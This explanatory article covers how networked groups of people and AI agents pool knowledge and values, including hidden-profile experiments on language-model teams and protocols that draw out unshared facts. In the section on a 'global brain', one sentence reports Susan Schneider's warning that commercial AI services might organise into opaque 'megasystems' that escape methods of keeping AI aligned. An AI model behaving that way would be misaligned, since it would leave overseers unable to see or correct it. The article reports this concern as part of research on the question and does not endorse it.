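# Do tightly networked groups of people and AI systems pool knowledge and values well?

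## What it means for a linked group to judge well

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems and reach sound judgments. Researchers study when a group does better than a capable person working alone. They first focused on human groups such as juries, markets and research teams. Many groups now also include language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to converse, reason and act. A human-AI collective is a group of people and AI systems whose members see and respond to one another's contributions before they reach a joint result. An agent is a language model that acts as a member of such a group.

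Suppose a company asks a panel of six to decide how its chatbot should answer people who want to know how to take an illegal drug more safely. A toxicologist knows which doses and combinations kill. A worker from a drug charity knows what clients do when a service turns them away. A lawyer knows the company's liability, and the parent of a teenager knows how children use the chatbot. The other two members are AI agents, one with access to records of past conversations and the other with access to the medical literature. Each member has facts the others lack, and their priorities also differ. The charity worker puts the survival of people who already take drugs first, while the parent wants no child to read a dosing guide. The panel therefore has to judge whether refusals drive people to worse advice, which is a question of fact, and how much risk to a curious teenager is acceptable to keep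 an adult user safer, which is a question of values. Aggregation means turning many members' information, judgments or preferences into one group result, and this panel has to aggregate all three.

### Who hears whom

Network researchers would draw each member of the panel as a node, and each channel through which one member sees what another contributes as a link. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. The path length between two members is the fewest steps a message needs to get from one to the other. Centralisation is the degree to which a few members hold most of the links. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) applies these terms to groups that mix people and AI.

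Six members can have at most 15 links between them. Three possible arrangements show how the measures come apart:

| Arrangement | Links | Density | Average path length | Most links held by one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every member hears every other | 15 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Ring: every member hears two neighbours | 6 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Star: one AI agent hears everyone, and the rest hear only that agent | 5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 5 |

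The star has fewer links than the ring, yet news crosses it in fewer steps on average. But every message passes through one agent, so the others lose whatever that agent omits or misreads. The complete arrangement has no such agent, but a mistaken remark by any member reaches all five others at once. In a dense network, like the complete arrangement, most members have direct links and news reaches everyone in one or two steps. In a centralised network, like the star, many members see the same few, who carry most of the influence. Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, argues that path length matters most when a group searches for a solution, and centralisation when it estimates a quantity.

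The links in a mixed group also differ in how much they can carry. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that two AI agents can exchange long messages quickly and with almost no loss, while human attention limits what passes between an agent and a person. The AI members can therefore be much more tightly connected than a diagram of the group's links suggests. On the panel, the two agents could agree on a reading of the records and the literature while the toxicologist is still typing a message.

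### Why a group can beat its members

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) gives the classic demonstration, from a weight-judging competition at an English livestock show. Visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the statistician Francis Galton obtained 787 usable cards. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the worksheets to correct some slips in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the middle guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean guess was exactly 1,197. But about half of the individual entrants missed by 35 pounds or more.

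High guesses had cancelled low ones. Centola gives an algebraic rule that holds for any set of guesses: the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. In Galton's data the standard deviation was about 62 pounds, but the mean guess was exactly right, so the members' average squared error equalled the variance. Under this rule, a group's average can never do worse, in squared error, than its members do on average, but it can still be wrong. Had every visitor guessed 100 pounds too high, the variance would have been zero and the average would also have been 100 pounds too high. Discussion usually draws guesses together, which lowers the variance, so it improves the group's average only if the members' average squared error falls by more than the variance does.

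For yes-or-no questions, the corresponding result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists its conditions: one of two options is correct, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and the voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake gives no hint about another's. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

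If voters are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441. A majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But when each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

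Voters can lack independence even if they never speak to each other. Those who have read the same misleading report will tend to make mistakes on the same questions, and *Bridging Dependence* warns that such correlated errors can erode or even reverse the majority's advantage.

Even under the theorem's conditions, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes as idealised, how much a group agrees is a poor measure of how well it has judged. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a person who consults several independent AI advisers will see them split, with at least two on each side. For 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the person sees a split about 61% of the time. Unanimity can also mislead, because a unanimous panel looks the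 same whether it is right or wrong.

### Standards for facts and for values

On factual questions, a group can be judged against its best member. Organisational psychologists call it strong synergy when a team matches or beats that member, and weak synergy when it only beats the average one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put language models into teams of four, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. This standard is demanding because, outside an experiment, nobody may know in advance who the best member is. The company could reasonably defer to the toxicologist on doses, but it has no obvious expert on what a teenager does after a refusal.

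Comparing a group's answer with an independent vote, meaning the majority or average of the answers members give before any contact, shows what the contact adds. If combining six private answers would have done as well as an hour of discussion, the discussion did not improve accuracy. Researchers who compare a talking team only with a single member can credit discussion with gains that a vote alone would have produced. Pappu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Choi and colleagues in which voting accounted for nearly all the benefit of having language models debate and then vote.

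A group can also judge less well than its members' combined knowledge would allow, which we can measure by comparing it with one person or model that has all the information. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) used hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option and the facts held by single members together reveal the right one. On three such tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, against 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. Agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, went from 0.8% to 23.3%, against 73.3% with every fact. Discussion helped both a great deal, but it closed only a little over half of the gap to full-information accuracy for people and less than a third for the agents.

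Values can't be checked this way. Jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether a value or a preference can be either. Centola adds that a vote may have another purpose, to balance competing interests fairly and peacefully, even if the group then performs less well. If the parent and the charity worker come to agree on every fact and still disagree about the chatbot, they have no equivalent of the ox's dressed weight to settle the matter.

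One can still judge whether the result represents people fairly. It does if it takes account of the values of everyone it affects, including those who spoke late or seldom. People who use drugs have no seat on the panel, so a result that all six members welcome could fail to represent them fairly.

The result should also reflect the views members hold after time alone with the relevant facts and arguments. It misrepresents a parent who gives way because five others have already agreed, but not one who changes position after learning that refusals push teenagers towards worse sources. This test matters more when machines summarise members' views. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes how language models can turn participants' responses into statements of agreement, and names misrepresentation among the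 risks.

Finally, minority views should survive, meaning that someone who reads the outcome can still find the losing position, with its reasons put in terms its holders would accept. This can conflict with faithfulness to reflection, because if good reasons persuade the whole minority, its view disappears even though nothing has gone wrong. A count of the remaining opinions is therefore not very informative without evidence of why members changed their minds.

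### What counts as tightly networked

Some tight networks are already common. When thousands of people put the same question to one assistant, the assistant is the centre of a star network, even if the people never meet. They form a human-AI collective in the full sense only when some people's contributions reach the others, for instance through a shared document. Teams of AI agents pass drafts and conclusions among themselves while a person supervises. In AI-linked discussions, language models translate, summarise or carry points from one group of people to another.

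Direct links between brains are at the speculative end of the range. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) sorts technologies for joint thinking by how directly they act on the brain and how freely information flows among the participants. Social media platforms score low on both. Software that pools many users' input to find a consensus acts indirectly but lets information flow in many directions. Existing brain-to-brain interfaces act directly and mostly carry information from a few senders to a few receivers. Devices that would directly link many brains, with information flowing in all directions, are the least developed.

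Their longest example is BrainNet, a 2019 experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders watched the screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read each decision from the electrical activity of the sender's brain and sent it over the internet to a receiver who could not see the game. The receiver got the two decisions through magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex, then chose, also through a brain reading, whether to rotate the block. In a second round, the senders could respond to the receiver's choice and the receiver could correct it. Each sender passed on only a yes or a no, but a panel would need to exchange reasons.

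Hopes for richer links rest on their greater bandwidth. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that connecting two people's brains with electrodes might let them communicate faster and more fully than speech allows. But it also notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and finds it unclear whether the connection would make people much better at hard philosophical problems.

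In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes a worldwide network of people and AI systems. In Schneider's account, AI systems come to exceed people in at least some important respects, and one or more of them spreads across the internet and works with the leading apps and search engines. People become working parts of this "global brain" by exchanging feedback with it, and a handheld device is enough to do so without a brain implant. Schneider holds that the AI systems and the human participants are already in place, and that the integrated system is hard to confirm today but likely within five to ten years. The argument is about whether such a network will form, and leaves open how well it would judge. Schneider does warn that separate commercial AI services might organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual methods of keeping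 AI in line with human aims.

### Three positions on dense linking

Louis Rosenberg, who founded Unanimous AI to build systems that connect human groups, thinks such systems are a safer way to reach superintelligence. In a guest article for VentureBeat, he argues that a superintelligent AI might not share human values, and that no one can predict whether the safety promised by current alignment methods will last. He proposes instead to connect large numbers of people into a system that can solve problems no individual could, with human values "inherent at every level" because people make up the system. His model is schools of fish and swarms of bees, which reach good decisions through constant interaction, with no leader and no vote. In Rosenberg's own design, people talk in small groups while AI agents carry points between them, so information spreads fast although most participants have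 no direct link. His argument assumes that a system containing human values will express them fairly in its output, but a system made entirely of people can still favour the loudest of them.

Critics of social influence argue from the wisdom of crowds that contact makes a group's judgment worse. A crowd's average is accurate because its members' errors differ, and in their view contact makes the errors alike. Centola describes a large body of research along these lines, some of which suggests that groups would judge better if their members did not communicate at all. Experiments on networks of language models give further reason for concern. Hemmatian and colleagues review these experiments and report that agents with too few links cannot pool what they know, while in networks with too many links "every error reaches everyone".

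Centola argues that how links affect a group's judgment depends on the structure of the network and on the task. Short paths help on simple problems because good solutions spread quickly. On complex problems, groups tend to do better when ideas spread slowly, since an unfamiliar idea often performs badly at first and needs time before more familiar ones crowd it out. When groups estimate quantities, contact has made the average estimate more accurate in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, the result has depended on whether the central member pulled the others towards the truth or away from it.

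Burton and colleagues (2024), in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, likewise expect both gains and harms. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, language models can help more people join a discussion by translating and helping them write, and can help a group find consensus. They can also leave out minority viewpoints that are scarce in the online text they learn from, and so create a false sense of agreement.

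The experiments behind Centola's view mostly linked people with people. An AI agent in the central position differs from a human member because it can send and receive more information than any person and can be copied many times. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that such an agent would speed up agreement and, on hard problems, make the group agree too early unless designers deliberately build in variety.

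## Why groups fail to share what only one member knows

A link between two members does little good unless one of them uses it to tell the other something new. Groups often spend a disproportionate share of their discussion on facts everyone already had, while facts that only one member holds go unmentioned or change nobody's mind. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s using tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone starts with point to the wrong option.

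### A hidden profile, step by step

In one task that Li and colleagues wrote, the four leaders of a village must decide whether to evacuate everyone to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know the same seven facts, and each knows one more that the others don't. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

| Who holds it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | A bridge over the river leads to West City |
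| All four | A tunnel leads to East Town |
| All four | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| All four | Hotels in West City are ready, with supplies |
| All four | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy |
| All four | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
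| Leader 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

Based on the seven shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. A mudslide has cut its trails and its school lacks privacy, while the other two places have good accommodation and, as far as anyone knows, open roads. No single private fact is enough to change that conclusion. Leader 1 knows that the river is high but still below the bridge. Leader 2 knows that more water is coming, but not how little the river can rise before it reaches the bridge. Leader 3 knows that a supply truck is near the tunnel, which may seem like good news. Leader 4 knows that a fire has stopped the truck, but not where.

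Each danger becomes clear only when two private facts are combined. The high river and the dam together mean the bridge will soon flood. The truck's route and the fire together mean the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. If Leader 2 doesn't mention the dam, West City still looks safe and has better accommodation than North Hill, so one member's silence can be enough to send the whole village to the wrong place.

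An independent vote can't solve a hidden profile, because the same facts have misled all the voters. Exchanging degrees of confidence may not help either. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two AI agents. One knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen, so the two learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. If they tell each other the connector types, they can see whether the two match. In a larger test, agents had to judge whether products met the requirements of an order. Combining their probabilities by the best available formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

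### Why shared facts come up more often

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985. Their participants met in groups to choose among three candidates for political office. Each candidate had 16 relevant characteristics, and each participant read about 10 of them. In one version, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that the same inferior candidate would look best to every member, and 67% of participants preferred that candidate before discussion. In another, they gave half of each group reasons to favour one inferior candidate and the other half reasons to favour the other. In both versions, the members of each group had enough facts between them to identify the best candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, who later repeated the experiment with changes, report in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that groups in such experiments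 typically choose an inferior one.

Part of the explanation is sampling. A fact that more members know has more chances to come up, even if nobody is secretive or biased. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* members know it, they all stay silent with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the fact comes up with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.3 in a group of four, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 0.76, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.30.

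The evacuation group is even worse off because it needs all four private facts. With *p* at 0.3, the chance that all four come up is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. For a 50% chance, each leader would need to mention their private fact with probability 0.84. Adding members doesn't help if each brings another indispensable fact. In a group of seven, a shared fact would come up with probability 0.92, but each private fact would still have only a 0.3 probability.

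Even when a member shares a private fact, it may have little effect. Members tend to judge new facts by the preference they formed before the discussion, so a leader who already favours East Town may hear about the supply truck and think only that supplies are on the way. Memory is biased in the same way. When Lightle and colleagues asked participants to write down what they had just read, the odds of correctly recalling a bad point about their favourite were about half the odds of recalling a neutral point.

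People also tend to think better of a speaker who mentions something they already know than of one who brings up something unfamiliar, perhaps because they can recognise the familiar fact as true. When the lawyer on the panel deciding about the chatbot mentions a famous lawsuit, the others can recognise it, but they can't vouch for what the charity worker has seen clients do. Members with doubts may also keep them private, as AI agents do in the model of discussion in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026).

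A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod statistically combined the results of 25 years of these experiments. According to Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, it found that groups talked substantially more about common facts than unique ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right option in a hidden profile than when every member had full information.

These experiments can't show how often real groups choose badly, because researchers choose the facts so that the shared ones mislead. When the shared facts point to the right option, a group loses little by leaving the rest unsaid. But members can't tell which situation they are in, because a hidden profile feels like an easy decision that everyone agrees on.

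### What happened when groups had money at stake

In Stasser and Titus's consensus version, a third of the participants did not start out with the preference the design was meant to produce. They may have disagreed about what makes a good politician, in which case some of the groups' "wrong" choices were only differences of taste. Lightle and colleagues removed this doubt by marking each characteristic as positive, neutral or negative, and paying every group member $1 for each positive one the chosen candidate had, less 50 cents for each negative one.

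In one of the elections, the best candidate had eight strengths and four faults and was worth $6, while the main rival had four of each and was worth $2. Each member saw all four of the best candidate's faults but only two of the eight strengths, so that candidate appeared to be worth $0. Each member also saw all four of the rival's strengths but only one fault, so the rival appeared to be worth $3.50. Nine in ten participants preferred the rival in elections of this design.

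Participants studied their sheets for three minutes, handed them in, and then met in groups of four for five minutes. They knew they might not have all the information. Even so, the groups chose the best candidate in only 2 of 18 decisions, which is worse than chance. In later rounds, they could bring their sheets to the meeting, and they chose the best candidate in all 12 decisions.

Such a large difference suggests that the failures had more to do with memory than with reluctance to share. Participants recalled, on average, only a third of what they had read. If *p* in the sampling formula is now the chance that a member remembers a fact, the group as a whole recalls 80% of the common facts but only 33% of the private ones. Even a group that pooled everything it remembered would then value the best candidate at about $1.05 and the rival at about $2.54, so it would choose the rival. Lightle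 and colleagues calculate that members would need to remember 58% of their facts for the best candidate to come out ahead.

They ran a second experiment with fewer facts to remember. Each participant saw four of each candidate's seven characteristics, and participants recalled 85% of what they saw correctly. If the groups had shared everything their members recalled without mistakes, they should have found the best candidate 78% of the time, but they found it 35% of the time. This was much better than the 5% of individuals who preferred the best candidate beforehand, but no better than chance.

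Most groups filled in their whole checklist of characteristics, and 93% chose the candidate who came out best on it, or tied for best. Lightle and colleagues attribute the groups' failures mostly to the 13% of facts that people remembered wrongly. If one member misremembers a common fact, the other three can correct it, but nobody can correct a mistake about a private fact, and in a hidden profile the private facts are the ones that support the best candidate. This also gives groups a sensible reason to spend so long on common facts, since only on those can members' memories conflict.

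If this account is right, written notes should help a human group more than telling its members to be open. It also suggests that AI agents should do well, because they can see the exact text of their facts throughout the discussion.

### The same test on AI agents

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They designed three by hand, adapted five from experiments on people, and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates written by GPT-4.1. They kept the candidates that GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. This ensured that the selected tasks were solvable but hard to guess.

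Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Agents that had to discuss and pool facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0%. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower than it did with full information. Neither a model's size nor how well it solved the tasks on its own reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do.

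To compare AI agents with people, Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants online in groups of four. Each group had 15 minutes to chat, and members earned $1 for a correct final answer and another $1 if the whole group got it right. On the three hand-designed tasks, people reached 64% of their full-information score after discussion, while GPT-4.1 agents reached only 32% of theirs. So the people were better at pooling what they knew, although they were worse at solving the tasks when given all the information. The comparison covers only one model from 2025 and three tasks, and the better Gemini models might have done as well as the people.

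Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse:

| Agents in the group | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The sampling formula predicts such a decline. Even if each agent had a 90% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts would come up 73% of the time in a group of three but only 48% in a group of seven. However, the larger groups had only five tasks for each size, and the tasks were different, so the experimental results are better evidence of a decline than of its rate.

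Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On the three hand-designed tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The drop after 15 rounds may be chance. But if each agent had an independent 30% chance of mentioning its fact in every round, all four facts would be out after 15 rounds in 98% of discussions, so the extra rounds plainly didn't work that way. Li and colleagues suggest that longer discussions reinforced an early, wrong consensus.

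Models from 2026 still show this gap. In tests by Babu and colleagues, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro were right 95.4% of the time when they had all the facts and 43.1% after taking turns to speak. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Qwen3.8-27B did better, reaching 68.8% after two rounds of debate. Anyone can download both models, and the strongest commercial models could do better.

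### Agents use what they hear but don't ask for more

A group can fail because its members don't disclose their facts, or because they can't combine the facts once they have them. Li and colleagues separated these causes on 18 HiddenBench tasks by automatically attaching everything an agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could usually combine the facts once they saw them. Adding a secretary who passively summarised the discussion helped less, raising GPT-4.1 to 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.3%, as one would expect if the missing facts had never come up.

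Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to consider information that others might have but haven't shared. Each agent finds that the group agrees and that the agreement fits its own facts, so it doesn't check whether anyone has a reason to disagree. The group then converges prematurely, settling on an answer before it has examined the unshared facts.

The instructions may have made this worse. The agents had no warning that their information differed, and the standard prompt told them to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent with eight facts and room for two has to guess which ones the others lack. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, they were right 36.7% of the time on the three hand-designed tasks. When it told them to share all their information, they were right 46.7% of the time. The higher score closes about half of the gap to the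 full-information score, so part of the original failure came from the agents not knowing that they had anything to share, but the other half of the gap remained even when they were told to share everything.

A group could also appoint a dissenter to keep it from agreeing too soon. Making one of four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but adding more adversarial agents lowered it again. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's agents were already sharing their facts well, and an agent that argued for the sake of arguing seems to have got in the way.

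### Protocols that bring the facts out

Designers can instead set who speaks and what each speaker must contribute. Li and colleagues tried a simple protocol in which each agent must bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading answer. They report that it closed much of the gap to performance with full information and helped models from different families.

Consilience, a system by Babu and colleagues, adjusts the conversation as it goes along. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system works out how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree, and estimates whether the last message added a relevant fact or repeated an old one. It then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply one fact that nobody has mentioned, or, if the agent has said little so far, give its most telling facts. Challenges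 and requests for explanation go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that it probably has the most left to share.

The simplest version follows fixed rules, such as requesting a challenge when the group is confident but recent messages contain little new evidence. Across 12 models, this version averaged 83% accuracy on HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%. When Babu and colleagues removed each kind of request one at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the one that draws out quiet agents.

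Consilience also has a safeguard that tries out every possible request before making one, and replaces the proposed request if it looks much worse than the best alternative. This takes much more computing, and its statistical guarantee covers only the system's own measure of progress, not whether the final answer is right. The safeguard also seems to add little accuracy. Babu and colleagues report that the same 12 models average about 82% when they use the rules without it, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing who speaks next and what to ask them.

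He and colleagues took on the problem of computing costs directly. A team of agents uses more computing than one agent does, so it may score higher simply because it has had more attempts. They measured each method's cost by how many agents working alone the same computing would have paid for. These are their results on HiddenBench for four Qwen3.8-27B agents:

| What the agents do | Correct | Cost, in agents working alone |
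|---|---|---|
| Post messages on a common board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Debate for two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Debate for three rounds, knowing that the facts are divided | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| Attach every member's facts to a shared record | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Forward only their own private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate method in the table and used the fewest resources. In the debates, agents sent one another conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and the recipients adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. The connector problem occurred here too, even though agents could have written anything they liked.

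Asking first can save effort when one agent has much more information than the other needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with up to 64 entries, and limited how much text could pass between them. The pair was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the other agent sent the code first. The advantage disappeared when the manual was compressed enough to send whole. Gemma, a smaller Google model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges when it was meant to ask first, and did no better than when it sent entries blindly.

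Some AI agents can arrange on their own for one member to gather all the facts. In an experiment by He and colleagues, each of four agents could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the discussions among Qwen3.8-27B agents, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact, which turned the group into a star network. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, and adding a planning round beforehand raised it to 82.2%. But the agents used about two thirds of their computing on negotiating and waiting, and the five other models tested rarely or never formed such networks.

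Training can also make agents better at sharing what they know. He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on messages from its own group discussions, keeping mainly opening messages that covered all the sender's private facts. After one round of this training in ordinary debate, the agents were no more accurate alone than before, but their groups did 17.7 percentage points better on tasks the agents could already solve individually. So a model can get better at passing on what it knows without getting better at reasoning.

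### Whether putting everything in one place solves it

If dividing the facts causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to give them all to one capable person or model. On HiddenBench, this would be a large improvement over ordinary discussion for nearly every model, and it would rival the best protocols. In He and colleagues' test, one agent with all the facts and the same computing budget was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the four agents that forwarded their facts, a difference of about one task in 65.

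Babu and colleagues report a larger advantage for the group. Consilience beat agents with full information by 13 percentage points on average. On a second set of tasks, planning trips for several people, even agents who merely took turns did better (49.8%) than agents who had every fact (36.6%). They suggest that a model can overlook or confuse facts that arrive all at once, and that conversation introduces them a few at a time. But the fully informed agents also had less opportunity to think, because they answered without discussion. When He and colleagues gave their fully informed agent as much opportunity to think as the group, nearly all of the group's advantage disappeared.

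Even those who have all the facts may not use them properly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who had all the facts from the start chose wrongly about 40% of the time. When Chu and Shen gave an agent a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, and it got all 25 only when allowed more reasoning. Other people's arguments can also lead to wrong choices. In a discussion that He and colleagues describe, the shared record contained every fact along with members' comments, and one comment misled even an agent that had read everything. This may be why the shared record scored lower than plain forwarding, which leaves the comments out.

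A group can also answer a question correctly when its merged record is incomplete or false. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided accurate medical facts about a patient among GPT-4o agents, then checked the agents' answer to a question about the patient and their reconstruction of the patient's record. Compared with an agent that had all the facts, the quality of the record fell by about 34%, but accuracy on the question fell by only 7% to 12%, because the question required only some of the facts.

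False information left in the record can do damage later, when someone uses the record for another purpose. Wan and colleagues took 100 cases in which agents had answered correctly although false information remained in their record, and asked for a broader plan of diagnosis and treatment. In 43 of them, the plan conflicted with one based on the correct record. The chatbot panel could have the same problem if it settled one question correctly, left a mistaken claim about overdoses in its notes, and relied on those notes for the next question. Wan and colleagues found that agents did better if they discussed their own evidence before they saw shared material that might contain errors.

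A complete record also helps people only if they can take it in. Lightle and colleagues' participants forgot two thirds of a single sheet within minutes, and a merged file would have been longer. Some facts can't go into a common file at all, such as what a drug charity's clients have told it in confidence. A group with such facts still has to rely on its members to recognise when something they know would change the decision. An AI system may be able to help with that without being shown the facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a facilitator that saw none of the candidates' ratings raised the share of three-person groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

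## How dense links speed agreement and narrow the search

Pooling facts is enough when the facts already point to an answer. A group designing a drug, a piece of software or a chatbot policy also has to find a solution that nobody has thought of yet, so its members share the solutions they have tried as well as the facts they know. Each member repeatedly chooses between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (adopting the best solution found so far). Dense links make exploitation easier, but members who adopt someone else's solution abandon their own ideas, one of which might have led to something better.

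### Peaks and valleys

Researchers picture this kind of search as a landscape. Each possible solution is a location whose height represents how well the solution works, and neighbouring locations differ by a single change. A peak is a solution that no single change would improve. A simple problem has one peak, so anyone who keeps making improvements will eventually reach it, but a complex problem has many, and someone who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one.

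Suppose the chatbot panel tests draft policies on volunteers and counts how many out of 100 come away understanding which drug combinations are dangerous. It is considering two features, and the (invented) results are as follows:

| Asks what else the person has taken | Gives detailed warnings | Volunteers who understand |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 35 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 |

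The question alone puts some people off, and detailed warnings alone are too long because they have to cover every combination. Together they work well because the chatbot can show only the warnings that apply. The policy with neither feature is therefore a low peak, since adding either feature alone makes it worse, although adding both would raise the score from 40 to 70.

Now suppose the lawyer's draft has neither feature and scores 40, while the charity worker's has only the question and scores 30. If the charity worker sees the lawyer's draft straight away and copies it because it scores higher, both are stuck at 40. If the charity worker doesn't see it, they may next try adding detailed warnings to their own draft, which raises its score to 70, and the lawyer can copy that later. Both then do better because they communicated less at the start.

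For larger landscapes, researchers often use the NK model. *N* is the number of yes-or-no components in a solution, and *K* is the number of other components that affect what each one contributes. When *K* is zero, the components don't interact and there is only one peak. Higher values of *K* produce more peaks. With 15 components there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible solutions, more than a small group can try.

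### Why fast copying can end on a lower peak

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation*, simulated groups of simple agents searching such landscapes. In each round, an agent checks its direct neighbours' solutions and scores. If a neighbour has a better solution, the agent copies it. Otherwise, it tries one change to its own solution and keeps the change if the score goes up.

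In a fully connected network, every agent sees the best starting solution in the first round and copies it. The average score jumps, but the agents then search only for small changes to that solution and stop when none improves it. In a lattice, where agents have links only to their nearest neighbours, the same solution takes many rounds to spread. Agents far away from it keep improving their own solutions in the meantime, and some of these lead to better results. The fully connected network does better at first, but on complex problems the lattice ends up with better solutions.

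Lazer and Friedman concluded that more efficient networks, meaning those with shorter paths between members, do worse on complex problems in the long run. Efficiency does not have this drawback on a problem with a single peak, because everyone's improvements lead toward the same solution.

Centola lists the assumptions the simulation depends on. Members decide in every round whether to explore or copy, they can copy only their direct contacts, they can see how well their contacts' solutions perform, and they don't know which solutions are popular in the whole group.

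### Experiments with people

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the prediction on 180 people trained in statistics. In each of eight trials, two groups got the same data and the same starting solutions. Each group had 10 people in seven of the trials and 20 in the other. The groups had 15 one-minute rounds to decide which variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. Most trials had 14 variables, which allow 16,384 different models, and the landscapes had 9 to 16 peaks.

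In each round, participants could add or remove one variable, or copy a better model from someone they could see. One group was fully connected, while in the other each person was linked to four neighbours on a ring. Members of the fully connected group saw only the four best models among their contacts, so both groups had the same amount to look at.

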